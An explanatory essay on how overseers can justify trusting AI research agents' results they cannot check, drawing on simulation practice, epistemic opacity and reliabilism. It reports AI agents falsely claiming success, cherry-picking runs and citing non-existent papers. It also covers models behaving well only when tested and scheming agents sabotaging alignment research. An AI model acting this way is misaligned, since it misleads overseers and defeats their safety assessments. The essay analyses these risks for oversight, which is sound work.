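# Trusting AI-Produced Research Results That Humans Cannot Fully Check

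## How simulations and AI research agents produce results

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reporting results. Most research agents today run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. They produce proofs, experiments and studies of AI safety faster than people can check them, and some of this work may rest on reasoning that people cannot follow. The overseer is the person or body that must still decide whether to rely on a given result, such as a journal editor, a company about to release a new system or a government institute.

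Computational science faced a similar problem decades earlier. A simulation is a program that approximates a system's behaviour by solving a mathematical model of it step by step. Engineers use simulations to design aircraft and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather, although nobody can follow every arithmetic step of a large one. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. Over the years, computational scientists developed ways to decide when to believe a simulation's output. How well these methods apply to research agents depends partly on where errors enter each kind of work.

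### A simulation, from system to interpretation

The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) follows one small simulation from start to finish. It models an aluminium rod striking the centre of a thick aluminium plate at high speed, a case that interests armour researchers.

The analyst first has to decide what to predict about this system, such as the depth of the hole, the amount of metal thrown backwards, or the fine structure of the plate after impact. Suppose the analyst chooses to predict only the depth, to within a couple of millimetres. That choice may already be a mistake, because a correct depth is little use to somebody who needed to know whether the plate would crack.

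The next step is the mathematical model, which is based on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Nobody doubts these laws in this setting, but they don't determine how aluminium responds to an impact. The analyst therefore also assumes that the impact is violent enough for the metal to flow like a compressible fluid, so that its strength and elasticity can be ignored. In a slow collision the conservation laws would still hold but this assumption would fail, and a prediction is reliable only when every assumption behind it holds.

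A computer cannot handle the model as it stands, because the model treats space and time as continuous. The analyst therefore discretises it, dividing space into a grid of cells and time into short steps, and replacing each derivative with a difference between neighbouring points. In the simplest scheme the slope of a quantity *u* at the point *x* becomes

(*u*(*x* + *h*) − *u*(*x*)) / *h*,

where *h* is the width of a cell. For a smooth *u* the error shrinks roughly in proportion to *h*, so the analyst can estimate it by running the simulation again on a finer grid, if the budget allows. Shock waves spoil this neat picture. They are nearly sudden jumps in pressure and density, and the rod sends strong ones through the plate.

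Then somebody writes the code or reuses existing code. The National Research Council calls bugs "the rule, not the exception" in code of any complexity. A single bug can make the output of an excellent model worthless.

The simulation's inputs are the dimensions and speed of the rod and tables of how aluminium behaves under pressure. In this example, the analyst knows the starting conditions exactly. Analysts who simulate turbulent flow seldom do, and that uncertainty may be much larger than all the others. Analysts have given most of their attention to uncertain inputs and much less to other sources of error, which the Council considered a gap in common practice.

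The simulation produces a picture of the plate with the rod about 0.7 cm deep in it and some delicate structure on the plate's surface. Interpretation can go wrong too. A reader has to judge whether such detail comes from the metal or the grid, without an exact solution for comparison, since nobody can solve these equations by hand for real materials in realistic shapes. The conference paper *Uncertainty and error in computational simulations* divides the work into nearly the same phases, from a conceptual model of the system through discretisation and programming to numerical solution. The paper's goal was a way to estimate the total uncertainty, which requires knowing how errors from separate phases combine. They may add up, but they may also cancel, so that a wrong model on a coarse grid gives the right depth by luck.

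### A research agent, from question to claim

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an autonomous research agent as a system that, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. These agents range from those that only propose hypotheses to those that go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

Suppose an overseer asks an agent whether a new training technique makes a language model more honest. This is a question in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Nobody can measure honesty directly, so the agent needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. It might choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. If the benchmark mostly rewards a cautious tone, the agent has departed from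 the overseer's question before writing any code.

The method sets out which comparisons the agent will make. A common flaw is a weak baseline, where the new technique beats an old one that nobody set up properly. A sound method also includes a held-out test, which uses data that played no part in developing the technique. Without one, a good score may show only that the technique works on the examples the agent used to develop it.

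An agent can make the same coding mistakes as a human programmer, as well as some different ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that writes a test for hidden misbehaviour and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might see the file name and behave well only for the test. Human reviewers are unlikely to look for this mistake because human researchers are unlikely to make it.

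The experiment's result depends partly on chance, because training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Reusing a seed repeats the same random choices, and changing it can produce a noticeably different model. An agent that trains with only one seed may therefore have got a good result by luck, and if it does not report the seed, nobody can repeat the run exactly.

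An agent can try forty versions of an experiment overnight and report only the one with the best result. Every number in the paper may be correct, but the paper can still mislead readers because they don't know about the other thirty-nine.

The last step is the claim, which can go further than the result supports. The write-up may cite a paper that does not exist or present half-finished work as complete. Bowkis and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in 2026, falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. Such tasks are an extreme case, and false reports like these are usually easy to catch by running the code. There is no similarly simple way to check a claim that an experiment supports a broad conclusion about honesty.

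The two sequences are alike, and similar errors can occur at most stages. The model of the plate leaves out the strength of aluminium, much as the benchmark leaves out some part of honesty. An important difference for the overseer is that a person made the choices in the simulation and could be asked about them later. The research agent makes many of these choices itself, and an outsider can inspect them only if the system leaves a record.

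Teams that build AI research systems often don't release the records an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or the execution traces (logs of what the agent did at each step). The sample is small and covers mainly computational research. Still, it is easy to check whether a team has released a file, and the survey's two coders agreed on this more often than on interpretive categories such as how autonomous a system was. Earlier automated research was better documented. Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist", a machine that ran genetics experiments on yeast, logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form so that a person could trace each claim back to its source.

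### Agents that study their successors

The overseer's decision matters more than usual when the research concerns the next AI system. A leading proposal for aligning AI far more capable than people is to have research agents do a growing share of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simple model of this plan from earlier proposals by Jan Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith.

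In the model, AI development is a sequence of agents, numbered from 0, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. The final product of their work is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where the bar means "given". An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated: of all the agents that receive a probability of 98%, about 98 in a hundred should turn out not to be scheming. An overall safety assessment can take the form of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report, a pile of experiments with a summary, or one expert's judgement.

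If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. The assessment must therefore also include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2.

The plan works by bootstrapping. It needs an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and each step up in capability must be small enough for one generation to do the research that the next requires. Because each step depends on the earlier ones, the risk accumulates. Suppose that Agent 0 is not scheming and that each of the next ten agents is assessed as 98% likely not to be scheming, with that figure calibrated on the condition that no earlier agent was scheming. The probability that none of the ten is scheming is then 0.98^10, or about 82%.

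Humans' role in the research changes over time. Early on, agents improve scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while humans choose the targets and put the assessment together. Some of this already happens. Even at this stage, agents make small judgements that affect the overall assessment, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Later, agents invent the metrics and research directions and also put the assessments together, increasingly using concepts unfamiliar to people. Human researchers then have a role like that of a funding body that reads reports on the work it funds.

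Bowkis and colleagues worry that such a programme could fail through ordinary errors that nobody notices, even if no AI is malicious. They set aside two other ways it could fail: a scheming agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, which the developers would at least recognise as a failure. Much of alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a benchmark score implies about a model's behaviour in the world. In physics a later experiment usually exposes a bad judgement, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake. The argument is based on a rough sketch of a programme, and nobody has yet run one through many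 generations.

### More results than readers

Reviewers are already short of time. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields post papers on the repository arXiv, usually before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, who screen papers for basic standards but do not referee them.

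On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped submissions for all researchers, calling the measure a stopgap. Each researcher may now submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once, according to Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors had been submitting many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap applies only to the person who submits, so a large group of co-authors can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) in Times Higher Education. One month is a short trial, but the rise suggests that the most prolific submitters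 were only partly responsible for the growth in submissions.

These totals do not separate AI-written papers from the rest, or good ones from bad. In theoretical computer science, the worry extends to papers that may well be right. The program committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences, observed in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers. Even so, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, which is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members if only one member reads each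 paper.

Under the other new rules in STOC's call for papers, all listed authors must be human, take responsibility for the paper, and disclose any substantive use of AI. They must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's instructions require a real author on screen and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A good talk is evidence that somebody understands the main ideas, but it is much weaker evidence that every lemma holds, because an author can clearly explain a proof that has a gap.

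A conference can also recruit more reviewers. According to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its review committee to 28,000 people. But most reviewers are unpaid and many are early in their careers, and Verma sees a real temptation for them to let AI do the reviewing. STOC openly allows reviewers to use language models to help check correctness, provided that they still judge the work themselves. If a reviewer relies on such a check, the overseer has to decide whether to trust it as well as the original AI-produced result.

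More reviewers would not help with an argument that no human can follow. Users of simulations have long had to act on output they could not retrace. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) put this problem as a question: "How should confidence in modeling and simulation be critically assessed?" The matching question for research agents is what could justify an overseer in relying on a result without checking every step.

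## What it means that a result cannot be checked

A reviewer who "cannot check" a result may lack the time, the training, the data or any standard to check it against. An overseer who wants to address the problem needs to know which of these is missing.

### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at time *t* if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at *t*. These are roughly the elements that bear on whether the process's output deserves belief. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could not know them all, given X's nature.

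Ordinary opacity depends on the person and the time, so a process that baffles a student today may be clear to them next month. Essential opacity does not go away with study, and Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. A person who checked one arithmetic step per second for 80 years, without sleeping, would get through about 2.5 billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. Humphreys concluded that some fields now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and that philosophers need a theory of knowledge that is not centred on people.

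*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) makes the definition more precise by treating the process as a justification, meaning an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. A person can fail to know the steps in two ways. The person may lack access to them, for example because the computer generates and discards them too fast for anyone to keep up. Or the person may be unable to survey them, which would require checking each step against a fixed set of rules in a finite time. People often have access to steps they cannot survey, since a complete log may be far too long to read.

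Durán and Formanek call a process essentially opaque if no human being with limited time, space and mental capacity could check it. This is a common-sense reading of "could not". If only logical contradictions counted as impossible, hardly anything would be essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in a person checking a trillion steps. They argue that a person with these limits may still be justified in believing the output if the process is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

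Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames the opacity of simulations on the people who build them. Scientists often write kludges, which are pieces of code botched together to get something working, and nobody fully understands them later. Good engineers instead divide a program into modules with clear boundaries, so they can test each part and trace an error to its source. Newman cites a study of one large software system in which defects that spanned several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next.

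Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity deliberately. A programmer who uses a ready-made routine to sort a list knows what the routine does and ignores how it works. Software engineers call this information hiding, and large programs would be unmanageable without it. Durán and Formanek also cite an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that nobody can test every path through a large program. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^100 possible paths, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

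Newman agrees that nobody can check every path but thinks well-built software makes this unnecessary. Modules let people find and fix errors even though they don't know every step, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Modularity helps less with research agents. An agent can write modular code, but the language model that chose the experiment acquired its abilities in training, and no engineer divided it into parts with known functions.

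### Five obstacles to checking

Humphreys had long computations in mind. An overseer of AI-produced research faces at least five obstacles, and each calls for a different remedy.

A result may be uncheckable because somebody withheld the data, code or logs. Releasing them solves this, often with little effort, but cannot recover what nobody recorded. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's image of an AI that arrives at a proof as if by helicopter. Mathematicians get the answer but miss what they would have learned about the surrounding mathematics on the way.

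A result may involve too many steps for anyone to check in a lifetime, even though each step is simple. A second program can check them, but the overseer then has to trust that program. Even a full record of the steps may be useless without further tools. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce only a mountain of tape, in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

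There may also be too many results to check. A competent reviewer could check any one paper, but not all those that arXiv receives in a month, even if none of the processes behind them is opaque. More reviewing time would help, as would tools that pick out the papers most worth checking. Disclosure can add to the load, because reviewers then have each paper's logs to read too. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more mistakes when they have to hurry through large volumes of AI-generated work.

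A result may rest on unfamiliar concepts. The physicist Mario Krenn's group uses AI to design quantum-optics experiments, some of which no human physicist had been able to find. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) reports that it usually took weeks to understand why such a design worked. The group then built Theseus, a program that represents each design as a graph (a network of points and lines) and removes everything unnecessary. People can usually understand its solutions immediately. In one case the researchers saw why a design worked and extended the idea to a more general kind of quantum entanglement. Physicists could also build and test these designs in a laboratory. Bowkis and colleagues, however, worry about alignment arguments that rest on rules of thumb an AI has picked up from vast amounts of data. Those rules may have no short explanation for a tool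 to extract.

The last obstacle is the lack of an agreed criterion of success. Without one, two experts can read every log, understand every concept and still disagree about whether the conclusion follows. Durán and Formanek's account does not cover this case, because surveying a justification means checking it against existing rules.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy task, which lacks such criteria. Examples include identifying the objects in an image and deciding what a research paper implies.

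Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people are very good at telling whether it does. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is also systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't solve this, because it reduces random errors but leaves the ones they share. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists eventually gave up the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

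Deciding which alignment research directions deserve resources is another such task, like judging what an honesty score implies. Researchers making models more capable have an easier time, since they can usually train a model, measure its score and try again.

People may be unable to check a result even when the question has a definite right answer. For example, nobody can go through a calculation with a trillion steps by hand.

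### From a short program to the four-colour theorem

Some opacity is ordinary and goes away with study. The execution of a program as simple as one that prints "hello world" is opaque to most people. Durán and Formanek point out that it isn't opaque to somebody who writes the program in machine code and understands the processor's circuits, because that person can justify every step. Once they know how a circuit adds two digits, they can treat the addition as settled and don't have to go back to first principles each time.

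The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and it took 11 years for anyone to show that it was wrong (Quanta Magazine, *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026). In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published what Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, calls the first major computer-assisted proof.

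Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of configurations, which are arrangements of neighbouring regions, and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest such map, because a smaller map would then need five colours too. So no map needs five colours. Kempe had thought that four cases were enough, but Appel and Haken needed 1,834 configurations and used a computer to show that these were reducible.

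The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable (somebody could write it out in a formal language).
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
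3. Confidence in a computer rests on empirical facts about the machine, so relying on one brings experiments into mathematics.
4. People therefore know the theorem only through experience, and the concept of proof has to change.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who cannot follow a good mathematician's argument doesn't conclude that it is a new kind of proof. Detlefsen and Luker argued that computers had introduced nothing new, since calculation by hand also has an empirical side. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a mathematician's.

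Prawitz's point matters most to an overseer, and the history of the theorem supports it. Appel and Haken did much of the proof by hand, using 487 rules to show that the list of configurations was complete. According to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently nobody ever fully and independently checked that part. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's story that at an early talk on the proof, people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, and people under 40 could not believe 700 pages of hand calculations. A later team used computers for both parts, and a computer-checked proof followed in 2005.

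Secco and Pereira also separate two senses of "survey" that Tymoczko tended to treat as one. Local surveyability is the ability to check each step, and global surveyability is the ability to see that the steps, taken together, prove the theorem. Mathematicians can see how Appel and Haken's argument fits together, but they cannot check all the cases themselves. Better tools have largely made up for this limitation, but they have not supplied an explanation. Cook observed in September 2026 that there was still no proof that a person could read and see why four colours suffice.

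Mathematicians still learn from the four colour problem. Earlier proofs guaranteed only that the network form of a map contains at least one reducible configuration or short obstructing cycle. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) proves that their number grows in proportion to the size of the map, *n*. This makes it possible to colour large maps faster, in time proportional to *n* log *n* rather than *n*².

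### Climate models, AI-found methods and safety judgements

A climate model also has too many steps to check, and its parts are tangled. Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, discusses Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg's claim that such models are "analytically impenetrable". Their modules interact continually, and they inherit old code and fixes from earlier models. When a model fails to match the climate record, scientists may therefore be unable to say which assumption is at fault. Newman suspects that the cause is poor engineering and could be avoided, and cites a study of defects in three climate models as evidence that not all climate models are so impenetrable. If Newman is right, better tools and habits would help a good deal. Climate scientists can at least compare a model with past observations, although Newman warns that its predictions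 are little better than speculation if nobody understands why it departs from those observations.

In 2026 Anthropic asked teams of research agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes most of the resulting methods as simple and intuitive, but calls a few "alien". One of these scores each training example partly by whether the weak model gave the same label to examples with similar internal representations in the strong model. It then keeps the better-scoring half for training. A person might not have thought of this method, but can understand it in a few minutes.

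Under the heading "Alien science", Wen and colleagues report that humans can still understand their agents' ideas, and that understanding and verifying them takes far less time than proposing them would. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", so they suggest training agents to make their work legible. Their claim about time is the impression of specialists who had worked on the same problem, not a measurement. It also applies more to the ideas than to the scores, since someone can understand how a method works and still be wrong about whether it will work on other data.

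A judgement that a model is safe can run into all five obstacles at once, and removing four of them would not settle the question. Even if the developer disclosed everything, the evidence fitted in ten papers, every calculation was correct and the overseer understood every concept, the overseer would still have to decide whether a model that behaved well in tests would behave well when it had a real chance to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can safely give it that chance and watch what happens.

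Tools may make the judgement easier by splitting it into smaller questions, such as how much people can learn about the new model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. That question is still fuzzy, and experts may disagree about it too. Splitting helps only if people answer the smaller questions more reliably than the original one, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds in alignment research.

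### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising AI assume that people can check work they could not have done themselves. Leike defends this assumption in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes far longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

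John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks such examples mislead people because they all come from problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* offers a counterexample from computer science. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

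Commenters on the post replied that an overseer can reject a program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a clearer one or for a proof. This is a good answer when clear solutions exist and the overseer can recognise them. Wentworth responded that someone who wants to deceive the overseer will look for work that seems clear but isn't. Wentworth also argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. One reply was that nobody would be competent to write papers by that standard either, and that a decent chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

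The required chance of catching a flaw depends on how much harm a missed one would do. A journal can retract a bad paper, but a developer may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. The exchange also showed that confirming a flaw differs from confirming that there are none. In Leike's example, somebody has already pointed out the bug, but to declare the whole code base free of bugs, a reviewer has to rule out every possible one.

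In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considers solutions generally easy to check, and infers that on this view people can delegate almost any kind of work. Wentworth doubts this, especially for conceptual work, such as noticing that an experiment does not measure what the researchers think it does.

Wentworth looked up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found estimates of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably have reproduced both numbers. Wentworth's explanation is that the shorter time measures how fast the molecules drift out of the gap between the cells, which is a different process. An experiment can probably settle this once somebody suggests it, so the hard part is noticing the unstated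 assumption. An overseer could ask a research agent whether a paper is missing an important idea of this kind. The overseer can usually judge whether an idea the agent names matters, but has no comparable way to check the agent's answer that nothing is missing.

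## Can a reliable process justify belief in an unchecked result?

An overseer who cannot check a result can still ask what kind of process produced it. Most people trust a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works, because thermometers are usually right. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source. Beddor (2026) describes it in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* as a leading theory of justification with well-known problems.

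Process reliabilism, the standard version of this view, was set out by the philosopher Alvin Goldman in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it produces mostly true beliefs. The required proportion is vague, but it can be less than 100% and must be well above 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) introduces the view with a man named Arthur, whose beliefs logically imply a conclusion that he accepts only because he hopes it is true. Arthur's belief in the conclusion isn't justified, because his good grounds played no part in producing it.

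One correct result is not enough to show that a process is reliable, because it may be luck. Goldman compares a reliable espresso machine with an unreliable one that happens to make a good cup. The two cups taste the same, but a good cup tomorrow is more likely from the reliable machine. Reasoning also needs good inputs. If a research agent made up its data, even a flawless analysis does not support its conclusion.

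Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief isn't justified, even though a reliable process produced it. An overseer who believed the results of a reliable but untested research agent would be in Norman's position. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that knowledge requires reliability but argues that reflective knowledge also requires access to the reasons for a belief. An overseer usually has to defend a decision to other people, and so needs evidence that the agent is reliable.

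### Computational reliabilism and its regress

Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism adapts Goldman's theory to simulations. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that show that the simulation is reliable.

They name four sources of reliability. Verification checks that the program solves its equations accurately, and validation checks that its results match the world well enough for their intended use. Robustness analysis looks for results that several models share. A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked before. Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within a plausible range.

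Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest of these sources because both rest on mathematics. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Climate scientists still have to rely heavily on expertise because they have little data for validation. Durán and Formanek do not quantify how much each source contributes, so an overseer cannot use their account to calculate the probability that a result is right.

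The account also faces a regress. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are untrustworthy even if the rest of the program is perfect. Researchers can test the generator, but then they need a reason to trust that test, and so on. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and say they cannot answer where it ends.

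A track record does not help justify trust in a process if the only evidence for it comes from that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, though she never checks the tank itself. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Some philosophers say the flaw is that this is a "no-lose investigation", one that could never have counted against the gauge. An overseer makes the same mistake by asking an AI agent to grade its own results and treating the grades as a track record.

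Goldman's theory suggests a better place to stop the regress, at processes such as perception, which start chains of justified belief without taking other beliefs as inputs. An engineer can check the simulation by firing a real rod at a real plate and measuring the hole. The measurement may be slightly wrong, but it doesn't depend on the simulation, so it could show that the simulation is wrong. The regress is therefore less worrying where people can make such measurements. It is more serious for a claim that an AI model is safe, because the available tests often rest on further judgements about what a test score means.

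### From simulations to research agents

The argument for extending this approach to AI research has four premises:

1. Tests from outside a simulation can justify belief in its result, even though nobody can follow all its steps.
2. These tests work by comparing the simulation's outputs with things that people know independently.
3. The outputs of AI research allow such comparisons.
4. The producer's errors are not selected to pass the tests.

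If all four hold, outside tests can also justify belief in an AI-produced result that nobody has checked step by step.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg's work gives a reason to doubt premise 2. Durán and Formanek quote his remark that modelling techniques have a history of successes and can bring "independent warrant for belief" to models built with them. For example, the simulation of the aluminium plate uses the conservation of momentum, which physicists have tested in many other settings, and that is part of the reason to believe the simulation at an impact speed nobody has tried. Durán and Formanek agree that well-grounded theory matters, but they think it is at best necessary and never sufficient.

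Research agents inherit less of this credibility. An agent can use standard statistics and well-tested software, but these do not show that it chose a suitable experiment or interpreted the result correctly. Overseers have no tested theory for determining when a language model's scientific judgement is sound. Trust in an agent would therefore have to rest more on comparisons with known results than trust in a simulation does.

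A reliable process may not be enough on its own to justify belief in an unchecked result. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. Wu and Zhang used more than 1,850 ID photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

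Durán argues that this score does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about either. A strict reliabilist could reply that the belief would be justified if the network were right this often about new people. But Durán also doubts that its accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of faces. Background theory helps because it gives people a reason to expect, or not to expect, that success on a test will continue elsewhere.

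Premise 3 holds best for results such as a program that either runs correctly or does not. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Physicists have long used library routines whose code they never read, but millions of people have used those routines and would probably have noticed a systematic error. A simulation that an AI agent writes for one problem is "an artifact with a population of one". It comes from a random process whose abilities are uneven in ways that users cannot see, and a wrong answer can produce as smooth a graph as a right one. Engelhardt concludes that the user must run the full set of checks on every such program.

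The argument is strong against trusting a new program because ordinary software is trusted. It shows that a new program has no track record of its own, so an overseer who wants to rely on past performance has to look at the agent that wrote it. Comparisons are still possible, and Engelhardt recommends several, such as running the program on a case with an exact solution.

Premise 4 is usually safe for coding errors in a simulation, since passing a test isn't normally why a bug arises or survives. But developers train and select research agents partly by their scores, so the errors that remain may be the ones that raise the score.

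### Which process has the track record?

A single result belongs to many classes, which may have very different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman raise it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* against any theory that makes justification depend on a process. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process could be perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each has its own reliability, and picking one seems arbitrary.

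Suppose people have checked 1,000 of a research agent's results and found 950 correct, a success rate of 95%. Suppose also that only 20 of these results were arguments about what an experiment implies for safety, and that 8 of those were correct. For the next such argument, 40% is the more relevant rate, but it is much less certain, because a standard 95% confidence interval with 20 cases runs from about 22% to 61%. The overseer could narrow the class further, to arguments about one kind of experiment, but would soon run out of checked cases. At the limit, the class contains only the new result, and its success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that result is true, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

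Goldman replies that people often judge reliability well without solving this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can see that her technique is reliable even though he cannot describe it in detail. His judgment is sound while Geraldine keeps taking similar shots, but he has much less reason for confidence if she moves to the far end of the court. Overseers are often in a similar position, because they want to use research agents on problems harder than those in the agents' track record.

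Other philosophers define the process by the factors that affect its accuracy, as lighting affects vision. This is useful to an overseer, who can group results by subject, difficulty and type of claim and see where the success rate changes. But it requires knowing which factors matter, and Engelhardt's point about uneven ability is that users often don't. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the danger. Durán reports that it had some success in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

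Track records also go out of date. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a forecaster's lifetime average understates how accurate today's forecasts are. A developer may replace the model inside a research agent every few months. The new model will probably be more capable on average, but the old model's record doesn't show whether the new one makes the same kinds of mistakes.

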